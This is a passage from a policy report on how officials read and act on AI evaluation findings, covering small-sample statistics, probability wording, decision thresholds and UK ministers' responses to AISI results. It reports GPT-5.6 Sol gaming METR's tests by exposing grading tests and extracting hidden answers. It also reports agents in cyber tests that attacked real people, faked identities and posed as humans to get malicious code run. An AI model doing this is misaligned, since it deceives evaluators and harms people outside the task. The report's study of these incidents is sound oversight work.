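Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent. With p = 0.6 it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83 per cent. Any rate between 31 and 60 per cent is compatible with both results.

Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison of the versions is useful. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37 per cent of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version, at up to 100 million tokens an attempt, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

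The newer version may still be much better. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI described the newer version's results as stronger but did not claim that the success rate had doubled. A fair one-line briefing would be that the newer version is probably more capable, but these runs cannot show by how much.

The Wilson interval covers only chance variation between repeated attempts on one network. If AISI had run the first version 1,000 times and it had succeeded 300 times, the interval would shrink to between 27 and 33 per cent, but nobody would know any more about how the model would do on a different network. For its Trends Report, AISI could estimate variation between tasks because it had many of them. It calculated a model's success rate on each task, usually over ten attempts, and divided the standard deviation of those rates by the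 square root of the number of tasks. The result estimates how much the average might differ with other tasks of the same kind. This method doesn't work with a single network, which gives only one success rate.

A briefing also needs to identify the model version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview and half as many as the second. An official could therefore hear that GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview or far behind it, depending on which version the adviser had in mind. Ten attempts each give little support to either claim.

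### One test, three headlines

On 26 June, METR (2026) reported a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. More attempts would not have solved the main problem with this test. METR gives each model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running, though it is easy to misread that way because it is given in hours.

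GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, so it calculated the time horizon in three ways. The headlines in the last column are invented, but an official could have received any of them.

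| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | New OpenAI model no better than its rivals |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | New OpenAI model can do almost two weeks' work alone |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | New OpenAI model can do almost seven weeks' work alone |

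Counting cheating as failure is best for comparing models, because METR normally does so. It may still understate this model's ability, since the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates honest programming ability, although an official who worries about hacking may think it relevant that the model found ways to exploit the test. When METR discarded the attempts, it lost all its data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work, a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

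METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. The reporters who focused on this unreliability served readers better than they would have by picking one number. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is a good briefing in its title alone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also led with the cheating. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

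METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol mostly on other evidence. Using the long-term trend and test scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. An official should know that this judgement relies partly on the developer's own figures. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

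METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR could become more worried, since the model may have learned to avoid detection. This point would be difficult to keep in a short briefing, and a minister who receives a yearly count of incidents would naturally take a fall as good news.

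### Words for odds

When evaluators have no figure, or do not trust the one they have, they use words instead, and people can take the same words to mean very different odds. In March 1951, an American national intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible for the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds he had meant. Kent had been thinking of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planners had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

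*Def of Estimative Expressions*, a later survey of analysts and policy officials held by the CIA, suggests that "serious possibility" never acquired a settled meaning. Analysts most often read it as a 60 per cent chance, and policy officials as 70 per cent. Only 49 per cent of the analysts and 55 per cent of the officials gave a number within ten points of their group's most common answer. Agreement was higher on "better than even chance", at 78 per cent for analysts and 87 per cent for officials.

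AI evaluations often use expressions that people in the survey interpreted differently. AISI wrote that its April result "indicates that" Mythos Preview can attack weak networks, and METR wrote that it did not "believe" GPT-5.6 Sol would automate AI research. Only 51 per cent of analysts came within ten points of the most common reading of "indicates that", and 55 per cent for "believe". Agreement on "could" was little better, and the word is even more ambiguous in a finding about AI. "The model could attack a hospital" may mean that it has the ability or that somebody might use it to do so. An evaluator can test whether the model has the ability, but whether somebody uses it that way depends on people the evaluator has never studied.

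One remedy is to give the words fixed meanings. Kent wanted this, and a later CIA essay, *On the Accuracy*, restates his rule that analysts should use such words as uniformly as possible, with "possible" and "may" implying no judgement of probability. But an official vocabulary works only if readers understand it as its writers do. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built vocabularies from evidence of how people interpret the terms. Readers understood these better than the ones then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. The most effective method drew out the full meaning that people gave each term.

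The other remedy is to give numbers. Many security professionals have resisted this because they think a precise figure for a subjective judgement creates false confidence and encourages rash decisions. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Lerner and Zeckhauser of Harvard tested this objection in survey experiments with national security professionals. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found that numerical assessments made decision-makers less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what the objection predicts. But when the participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among those who were worst at the task. The objection therefore seems partly right about the people who produce the numbers.

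Expressing probabilities in words instead of numbers also makes them less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the broad categories that common verbal expressions imply, and the forecasts became less accurate. An evaluator's judgement about a new AI model may not contain as much information as a forecast from a tournament whose participants get regular feedback, so this finding is weaker support for giving exact odds of, say, a loss of control.

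Overconfidence among the people who produce the numbers may be fairly easy to reduce. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty. It would cost AISI or CAISI almost nothing to give that training to evaluators and the officials who write briefings.

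False precision is a real danger with AI results, but it is better to report the uncertainty than to leave out the numbers. METR's figure of 71 hours is misleading only when given without its interval. Similarly, writing "3 of 10" instead of "30 per cent" lets readers see how little testing was done. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. Officials need to hear both, because three successes in ten and 300 in 1,000 suggest the same probability but deserve very different confidence.

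### Findings with or without advice

A briefing can also include policy advice, but AISI left this out of its Trends Report, so others decide how to act on the evidence it supplies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the government will use the report to inform policy decisions, and that AISI's findings feed into its daily dealings with companies, national security bodies and other countries.

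AISI has not always kept to that division. It ended its April post on Mythos Preview by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep comprehensive logs. In May it left detailed advice to the NCSC, but still urged investment in basic security. On 12 October it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

Later that month, AISI also recommended that other evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. The recommendation comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which studied an incident from July. During one of AISI's own cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned,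 on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Without the recommendation, an official could easily dismiss the behaviour because the model thought it was only a test.

On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices include restricting what agents can access and building ways to stop them quickly.

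These technical recommendations are for developers, evaluators and organisations that run computer networks. It is harder to decide whether evaluators should also tell ministers which policies to adopt. The main argument against doing so is that it would make their findings easier to dismiss. If AISI called for mandatory licensing, opponents of licensing would have reason to attack its measurements. Developers, whose cooperation is voluntary, might also hesitate to give their models to a body that campaigns to regulate them. And expertise in testing models does not qualify evaluators to judge how a delay would affect hospitals or exporters.

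The argument for letting evaluators mention decisions is that somebody will draw conclusions from the finding anyway, and that person may understand the test less well. "Three of 10 attempts" does not suggest any particular decision to a minister. Weiss's condition that research needs a well-defined decision to inform is hard to meet if the evaluators, who know the most about the result, are not allowed to mention any.

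Evaluators can meet much of this need while leaving the choice of policy to ministers. AISI could tell a minister that the Mythos result matters for departments with small, poorly defended networks, that it gives no evidence about well-defended ones, and that success by a model against active defenders would be more serious. If evaluators want to recommend something, they can do so under a separate heading. *On the Accuracy* describes a similar separation in intelligence work, where drafters had to distinguish their estimates from statements of fact.

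## How officials weigh what they are told

An official who has read and understood a briefing must still judge how far to believe the finding and whether the likely harm justifies the downsides of acting. Either judgement can lead to a decision to do nothing, and a simple decision rule helps to tell the two apart.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose an official has the power to delay the release of a new model. A delay has a cost, C, even if the model would have been harmless, because customers wait and the developer loses sales. If the official allows the release and the model does serious harm, the loss is L. Let p be the probability of serious harm, and assume for now that a delay would prevent it. The official should delay when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

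p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L

In this invented example, an official considers serious harm 20 times as bad as a delay. The official would therefore delay a release if the chance of serious harm were above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. The official initially puts that chance at 2 per cent, so without further evidence the release goes ahead.

An evaluator then warns that the model is dangerous. The official believes that the evaluator would give this warning about 80 per cent of the models that would do serious harm (the test's sensitivity), but also about 20 per cent of those that would not (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would do serious harm, and the evaluator would warn about 16 of them. The evaluator would also warn about 196 of the 980 harmless ones. A warning is therefore right in 16 cases out of 212:

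(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.016 ÷ 0.212 ≈ 7.5 per cent

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability given new evidence. More than nine warnings in ten would be false alarms, but the official should still delay the release because 7.5 per cent is above the threshold. Small changes in the official's beliefs reverse the decision.

| What the official believes | Chance of serious harm after the warning | Threshold | Decision |
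|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of harm 2%, false alarms 20%, delay costs 1 | 7.5% | 5% | Delay |
| The same, but false alarms 50% | 3.2% | 5% | Release |
| The same as the first row, but delay costs 2 | 7.5% | 10% | Release |
| The same as the first row, but starting chance of harm 1% | 3.9% | 5% | Release |

Officials with the beliefs in the last three rows release the model despite a warning. Each of them weighed the finding, and none reasoned badly. But if the model then does serious harm, the public will see only that an official had a warning and did not act on it.

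Officials may fail to act because they distrust the tester or because acting costs too much, and these causes call for different responses. The official who expects 50 per cent false alarms needs evidence about the test's record, and would delay the release if persuaded that the rate was below about 31 per cent. Another warning of the same quality, even if fully independent of the first, would raise the probability only to about 4.97 per cent, which is not quite enough. The official who thinks delay costs twice as much already trusts the test. A much better test could still change that official's mind, but it may be easier to find a cheaper precaution, such as releasing the model to a small group of customers first. An official who starts from 1 per cent needs some reason to think that models of this kind are more dangerous than they seem.

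In practice, a delay may not prevent the harm, for example because a rival is about to release a similar model. If a delay removes only half of the risk, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of frontier AI evaluations, and it would be hard to measure, because a finding can be correct about what a model can do and still be a false alarm about harm. AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over the Zero Energy network could be right even if no serious attack follows. Officials therefore have to guess how much weight to give a warning, and their preferences can influence the guess. Simply because they dislike delays, some may assume that 50 per cent of warnings are false alarms.

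### Getting a finding read, and believed

Researchers have tested parts of this process on real officials, though mostly on subjects far from AI. The exception is an experiment on attention, which officials must give a finding before they can weigh it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They sent each office one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages offered expert information, some told a story about AI, and the rest only described the think tank. Their summary for general readers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), mentions a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

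Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked on the fact sheet or story, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, so stories worked at least as well. These are relative increases, not the shares of offices that responded. A click is also weak evidence of what a legislator came to believe. A vivid incident such as the Hugging Face attack may get officials to read a finding, but this experiment gives no reason to think that people who come for the story weigh the evidence any better.

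Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more overall. This is a problem for anyone trying to inform the others, which probably have less access to information of their own.

A spoken briefing is closer to how a minister hears about a finding. Adam Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills for about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He briefed each legislator on four bills picked at random, then compared their positions on those bills with their positions on the rest. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents this work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. Zelizer was working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, so his listeners may have trusted him more than they would trust an unfamiliar agency.

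*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compares how officials revise their beliefs with Bayes' rule. It draws on a survey of 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid officials and researchers. Senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these, which makes the small share of policymakers less of a limitation.

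Participants estimated how much two hypothetical programmes, cash transfers and free school meals, would raise school enrolment. They spread probabilities over a range of possible effects, saw the results of two studies, and then did the same again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the new results were better or worse than the participant had expected. They also varied whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. They then calculated how far each participant had moved towards the new evidence:

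new estimate = old estimate + k × (new evidence − old estimate)

The value of k ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the evidence to 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The odds that a participant moved more than halfway were about twice as high after good news as after bad. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses. The measurements were noisy, with only 55 per cent of k values falling between 0 and 1, so many participants may have misunderstood the exercise or been careless with the sliders.

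Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, although they knew less about the programmes. They were not significantly more biased than researchers in how they responded to evidence. Vivalt and Coville estimate that, after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 under Bayes' rule. The participant's 95 per cent interval would also be 31 per cent narrower than it should be.

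Uncertainty had more influence when participants handed out real money. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. People also took more account of precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, which is another reason to write "3 of 10" in a briefing.

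If officials treat AI findings in the same way, news that safeguards have improved will influence them more than news that testers got round the safeguards. But the preference for good news may not be general. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found little evidence of it among 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. These officials estimated the effect of a programme for young children, and many then learned the result of a real study. On average they gave the research substantial weight, and more when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates. To see a result, they also gave up an average of about $36 worth of their tickets in a lottery for a free trip to the United States.

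Neither of these experiments dealt with a subject that already divided politicians. Danish city councillors argue constantly about whether private companies should provide public services, and in November 2014 political scientists invited all 2,445 of them to take a survey about information in local politics. The 954 who replied saw made-up figures on how many people were satisfied with two schools, or with two providers of road maintenance, and had to say which performed better. The better school had 84 per cent satisfaction and the other had 75 per cent, but the councillors saw raw numbers and had to work out the proportions.

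When the labels were just "A" and "B", about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly. When the labels were "public" and "private", their answers depended on their politics. An estimated 84 to 98 per cent answered correctly among councillors whose views the figures strongly supported, compared with an estimated 38 to 61 per cent among those whose views the figures most contradicted. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

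Giving councillors more evidence did not narrow the political gap in their answers. In a third experiment, on rehabilitation centres, they saw one, three or five sets of figures, all pointing the same way. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between the two political extremes grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mostly because councillors who liked the correct answer identified it more often, while the others changed little. When the public centre did better, the growth in the gap was not statistically significant.

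Many of these councillors misread the numbers. They were asked only which provider did better in the figures shown, so prior knowledge does not excuse a wrong answer. Long experience of private schools could justify scepticism about a few figures, since under Bayes' rule strong prior knowledge should limit how far new evidence moves a person. The official in the table who distrusted the tester is a different case, because that official understood the warning and gave it little weight.

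Christensen and Moynihan found that requiring people to justify their answers reduced bias among Danish voters, but that politicians were more resistant. The requirement worked best on the voters most interested in politics, which tentatively suggests that the politicians' resistance comes from their job and not from the kind of person who enters politics.

How far the Danish results apply to AI depends on whether officials have taken sides on it. In 2021, Schiff and Schiff found legislators equally receptive to ethical and economic arguments about AI, whatever their party. Early AI policymaking in the United States also appeared bipartisan. Later developments cast doubt on this, so *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Schiff, 2025) surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states to study how partisanship takes hold. If AI becomes as divisive as private schools are in Denmark, some officials will probably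 misinterpret even a clear evaluation result, and sending them more results may not help.

### From belief to policy

Convincing an official is useful only if something changes afterwards, and Hjort and colleagues went further than most researchers in tracking whether it does. At a 2016 convention for new mayors in Brasília, they invited a random selection to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several trials in which such letters had worked. Of the mayors invited, 37.9 per cent came.

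Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending the letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. Because most of those invited did not attend, this amounts to roughly four points across the whole invited group. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, so they were easy to adopt, and the result may not carry over to a decision that stops a company from launching a product. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without research behind it might have worked equally well.

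Governments don't always act even on their own evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. City staff had helped design the messages and approved them. The changes cost little, and the cities had dealt with political objections before the trials began. Even so, the cities later adopted only 27 per cent of the changes.

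| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Negative result / statistically significant positive result | 25% / 30% |
| Smallest third of effects / largest third | 17% / 38% |
| City employee who ran the trial had left / still worked there | 19% / 33% |
| Message created for the trial / message the city already sent | 12% / 67% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities were not significantly more likely to adopt the messages with the largest effects than those with the smallest. The best predictor by far was whether the city had already been sending a message of that kind. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 changes to existing messages, but only 6 of the 52 new messages. The gap was similar for online messages, so the price of paper and postage does not explain it. It also appeared between trials within the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the main cause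 was organisational inertia. Somebody can change the wording of a letter that already goes out every month, but a new letter also needs a budget, a person to handle it and a place in the calendar, which nobody arranged after most of these trials.

This kind of neglect does not fit the threshold rule well, because often nobody seems to have decided against the evidence. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, higher priority from decision-makers was among the most popular answers and stronger evidence was among the least. If the cities had adopted every effective change, the outcomes they were targeting would have improved by an average of 2.70 percentage points, but the actual improvement was about 0.89.

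The AI cases show a similar contrast. The NCSC could fit the Zero Energy result into advice it already gave, but Services Australia apparently had no routine for handling the wider meaning of OpenAI's email. A finding that needs a new office or procedure may go unused even when all its readers agree with it.

### Why leaders and analysts clash

Political scientists have used the history of intelligence, rather than randomised trials, to explain how leaders treat expert assessments. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites a 2010 argument by Robert Jervis, a professor of international politics at Columbia University, that conflict between policymakers and intelligence officers is guaranteed because their needs and perspectives differ.

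The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises his reasons. Presidents have a political need for intelligence that helps them sell a policy to the public. They also have a psychological need to believe that one policy is clearly better than the alternatives, particularly when lives depend on it. So they try to persuade themselves and everyone else that their choice is better in every respect, though there is no reason to expect that it will be. It is harder for them to do this when an analyst lists the drawbacks of that choice.

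Jervis sees some value in confidence, because a leader's doubts can spread to the people who have to carry out a policy and ruin it before it starts. A minister who sounds certain in public may therefore have understood every caveat in the briefing, so speeches are poor evidence of what leaders believe.

Good news can be unwelcome to officials when it undermines their policy. Lyndon Johnson was not pleased when the CIA told him that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, because his policy assumed that they would. Vivalt and Coville found that people respond more to good news, but in their experiment good news about the world was also good news for the programme, whereas the CIA's assessment undermined Johnson's policy. Similarly, a minister who has justified a strict new law by the danger of AI may resist a finding that a model is less capable than expected, and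 one who opposes regulation may resist a finding that it is more capable.

Steinberg, who has worked in both intelligence and policy, also says in *Policymakers Perspective* that policymakers want certainty, which analysis cannot give them. But he puts part of the blame on each side's failure to understand what the other can offer. Barry, Davis and colleagues, in *Bridging the Intelligence-Policy Divide*, treat poor communication between analysts and policymakers as a separate weakness from analysts' failure to predict events and policymakers' failure to heed warnings. If misunderstanding and poor communication are part of the problem, better briefings and more regular contact should help.

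Richard Betts was more pessimistic. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he argued that reorganisation cannot prevent intelligence failures, and that the major ones are due mainly to leaders' psychology, not to analysts missing the relevant data. Theories built on famous failures need some caution, however, because historians write about ignored warnings that came true far more often than about those that came to nothing. In the invented example above, 196 of the 212 warnings were false alarms, and an official who dismissed one of those would never appear in a book about intelligence failure. Leaders may therefore be better judges of warnings than they appear in the literature.

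Joshua Rovner asks why leaders sometimes ignore an intelligence assessment and sometimes try to change it. Rovner (2012) regards some friction between leaders and intelligence agencies as normal. His doctoral dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), describes three ways the relationship breaks down. In neglect, leaders ignore intelligence or pick out the parts that support them. In what he calls excessive harmony, leaders and agencies stop challenging each other and share the same blind spots. In politicisation, leaders manipulate estimates to match their policy, either directly, by rewarding or threatening analysts, or indirectly, by hinting at the answer they want.

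Neglect is fairly easy to explain, Rovner says, because people with strong views tend to disregard or reinterpret information that contradicts them. Politicisation is more puzzling, because a leader is free to ignore an agency and risks a scandal by pressing it to change its conclusions. Rovner explains it by domestic politics. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs to win people over, and an intelligence agency is an unusually persuasive ally because the public assumes it knows secrets nobody else does. The leader therefore has a reason to seek the agency's support rather than ignore it.

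Rovner tested this on three pairs of cases, about Vietnam, the Soviet nuclear threat and the Iraq war. He found that domestic politics strongly affected whether leaders politicised intelligence, and that organisations and individual personalities explained it less well. The Vietnam pair fits his argument best, because the same administration first ignored intelligence and later politicised it.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a minister who has made no promises can ignore an unwelcome evaluation. Once the minister has publicly staked a controversial policy on a model being safe, or dangerous, opponents can use the same evaluation against the policy, which gives the minister a motive to have it changed. The motive should be strongest where the public trusts the evaluator and nobody else can check the result. Outside researchers can test a released model themselves, so a minister would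 gain less by pressuring AISI about it than about a classified test of an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot repeat.

Political pressure is hard to prove. Jervis thought people made the charge of politicisation too easily, and asked how anyone could tell a politician who wants careful work from one who wants a different answer. He suspected that observers usually decide according to their own side in the policy debate. If a minister asks AISI to repeat a test because ten attempts are too few, the request is statistically sensible. It would be more suspicious if the minister had accepted ten attempts whenever the result was welcome.

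In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different evidence when they judge an adversary's intentions. Leaders give great weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side. Intelligence agencies rely on what they have the expertise to track, which is usually military capabilities. She developed the argument from British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations.

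Her theory does not imply that the agency is always right. A state may build up its army out of fear, so counting its tanks can give a false impression of its intentions, and a leader may learn something real in a long conversation. The agency and the leader can also disagree without either being irrational, because they may be looking at different evidence and answering slightly different questions.

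AI evaluators resemble the intelligence agencies in this respect. They measure what a model can do, but have no comparable test of whether its developer will maintain its safeguards or report its incidents. A leader who has met the developer's chief executive may have a view on that, which may fill a gap. The danger is that the leader also treats the chief executive's sincerity as evidence about the model. Honest executives can be mistaken or uninformed, as OpenAI's presumably were in the weeks after the Medicare breach.

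### Conditions for discounting a finding

Each of these accounts leads to a different expectation about when officials will give a finding little or no weight:

- Under the threshold rule, officials discount a warning when they think the evaluator raises too many false alarms, when the harm seemed very unlikely beforehand, or when acting costs a lot compared with the harm it would prevent.
- If motivated reasoning is at work, officials with strong political attitudes misread findings that contradict them, and more evidence of the same kind does little to correct this.
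- In an organisation with a lot of inertia, staff may accept a finding and still not use it, because no existing routine covers it and no senior person has made it a priority.
- Jervis would expect leaders to discount findings that are full of caveats, or that reveal drawbacks in a policy they have to defend.
- On Rovner's theory, leaders neglect findings that conflict with their beliefs. Once they have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy, they are more likely to press for a different finding.
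- From Yarhi-Milo's work, one would expect leaders to discount measurements of capability when they have met the other party and formed a different impression.

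## Findings that changed what a government said or did

British ministers responded publicly to three AISI findings in 2026: one about a model's hacking ability in April, one about agents that misbehaved during a test in August, and one about the automation of AI research in November. They responded within days, so they had not discounted the findings altogether. It is harder to show that a finding caused what the government did next, because governments often answer bad news with measures they had already planned.

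### April: a warning to business

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but kept it from general release, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The Indian Express reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. AISI published its results six days after the announcement. On 15 April, at most eight days after those results, Liz Kendall, then the science and technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, sent an open letter to business leaders.

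The ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *AI cyber threats* that the most serious cyberattacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. They cited AISI as having found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, in a statement quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The summary on AISI's own website describes "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges, which are short hacking exercises, and "significant improvement" only on simulated attacks with many steps. The ministers merged the two results into one strong claim. That probably did little harm, since a company director deciding whether to spend more on security would have made the same decision from either version.

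The letter recommended existing measures. According to Cyber Exchange's *AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers asked companies to take cyber security seriously at the top of the organisation, and told larger ones to use the government's 2025 Cyber Governance Code of Practice. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, wrote to the Financial Times at the same time to urge organisations to raise their basic standards. The NCSC's later response to the Zero Energy result in December also repeated familiar advice with greater urgency.

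The evidence about the financial authorities is weaker. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie writes that the chancellor told banks to brace for a major security event. But Ritchie links this warning to the thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, which Anthropic itself had announced. The Treasury may have reacted to Anthropic's claims and paid little attention to AISI's tests.

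Kendall also used the evaluation in diplomacy. On 28 April she said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of AI security institutes in July. The exact scores mattered little for this purpose, because Britain could offer other middle powers results on a model they could not test.

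In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received early access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and that this access had served to "identify risks in advance" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the answer, the minister did not name any risk or any decision that followed from one.

The letter to business was a modest instrumental use of AISI's result, which gave ministers much of their reason for writing. The decision to write was easy to make and bound nobody. If government files showed that officials had decided to send the letter as soon as Anthropic announced the model, before they had AISI's results, the use would be closer to symbolic. A supervisory order to banks based on the tests would be a much stronger instrumental use than anything on the public record.

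### August: agents that went after real people

In early August AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's experimental Mythos 5 and OpenAI's then-flagship GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. The Indian Express reports that in the worst incident, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human while seeking a person's approval to run malicious code on a live website.

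The following day, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave the newspaper a statement calling the actions "deliberate" and "deceptive". He did not mention their targets, although AISI had written of "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". He also reassured readers that the actions had failed, that AISI had stopped them quickly, and that the public did not have the versions tested. The activity could have been both sustained and quickly stopped, since an agent can take many steps in a short time, but someone who read only the minister's statement would have imagined a smaller incident.

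Narayan mainly argued that finding such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". This is a fair defence of testing, though it also suited the government, since the tests were its own. He did not explain how agents in a state laboratory came to reach real people, and he announced no change of policy. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure the week before. It had reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and it paused those evaluations while it added safeguards.

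On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asks what reporting requirements apply to such incidents, whether they are adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from developers are still sufficient. It does not mention the incidents in AISI's own tests a month earlier, which AISI had disclosed. The break-in at Hugging Face, a well-known company, apparently made more of an impression than the failed attempts AISI reported.

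Onwurah asked for an answer by 18 September. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of another committee, who had asked about the government's approach to regulation. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.

Narayan's use of the August finding was therefore symbolic. He cited it to support an institute that the government already valued and intended to keep. His use would count as conceptual if records showed that officials reconsidered mandatory incident reports because of the disclosure, and as instrumental if a reporting rule followed from it. AISI's researchers made more practical use of the incident than ministers did, since it led them to recommend in October how evaluators should treat bad behaviour in simulations.

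### November: two calls, a letter and a hearing

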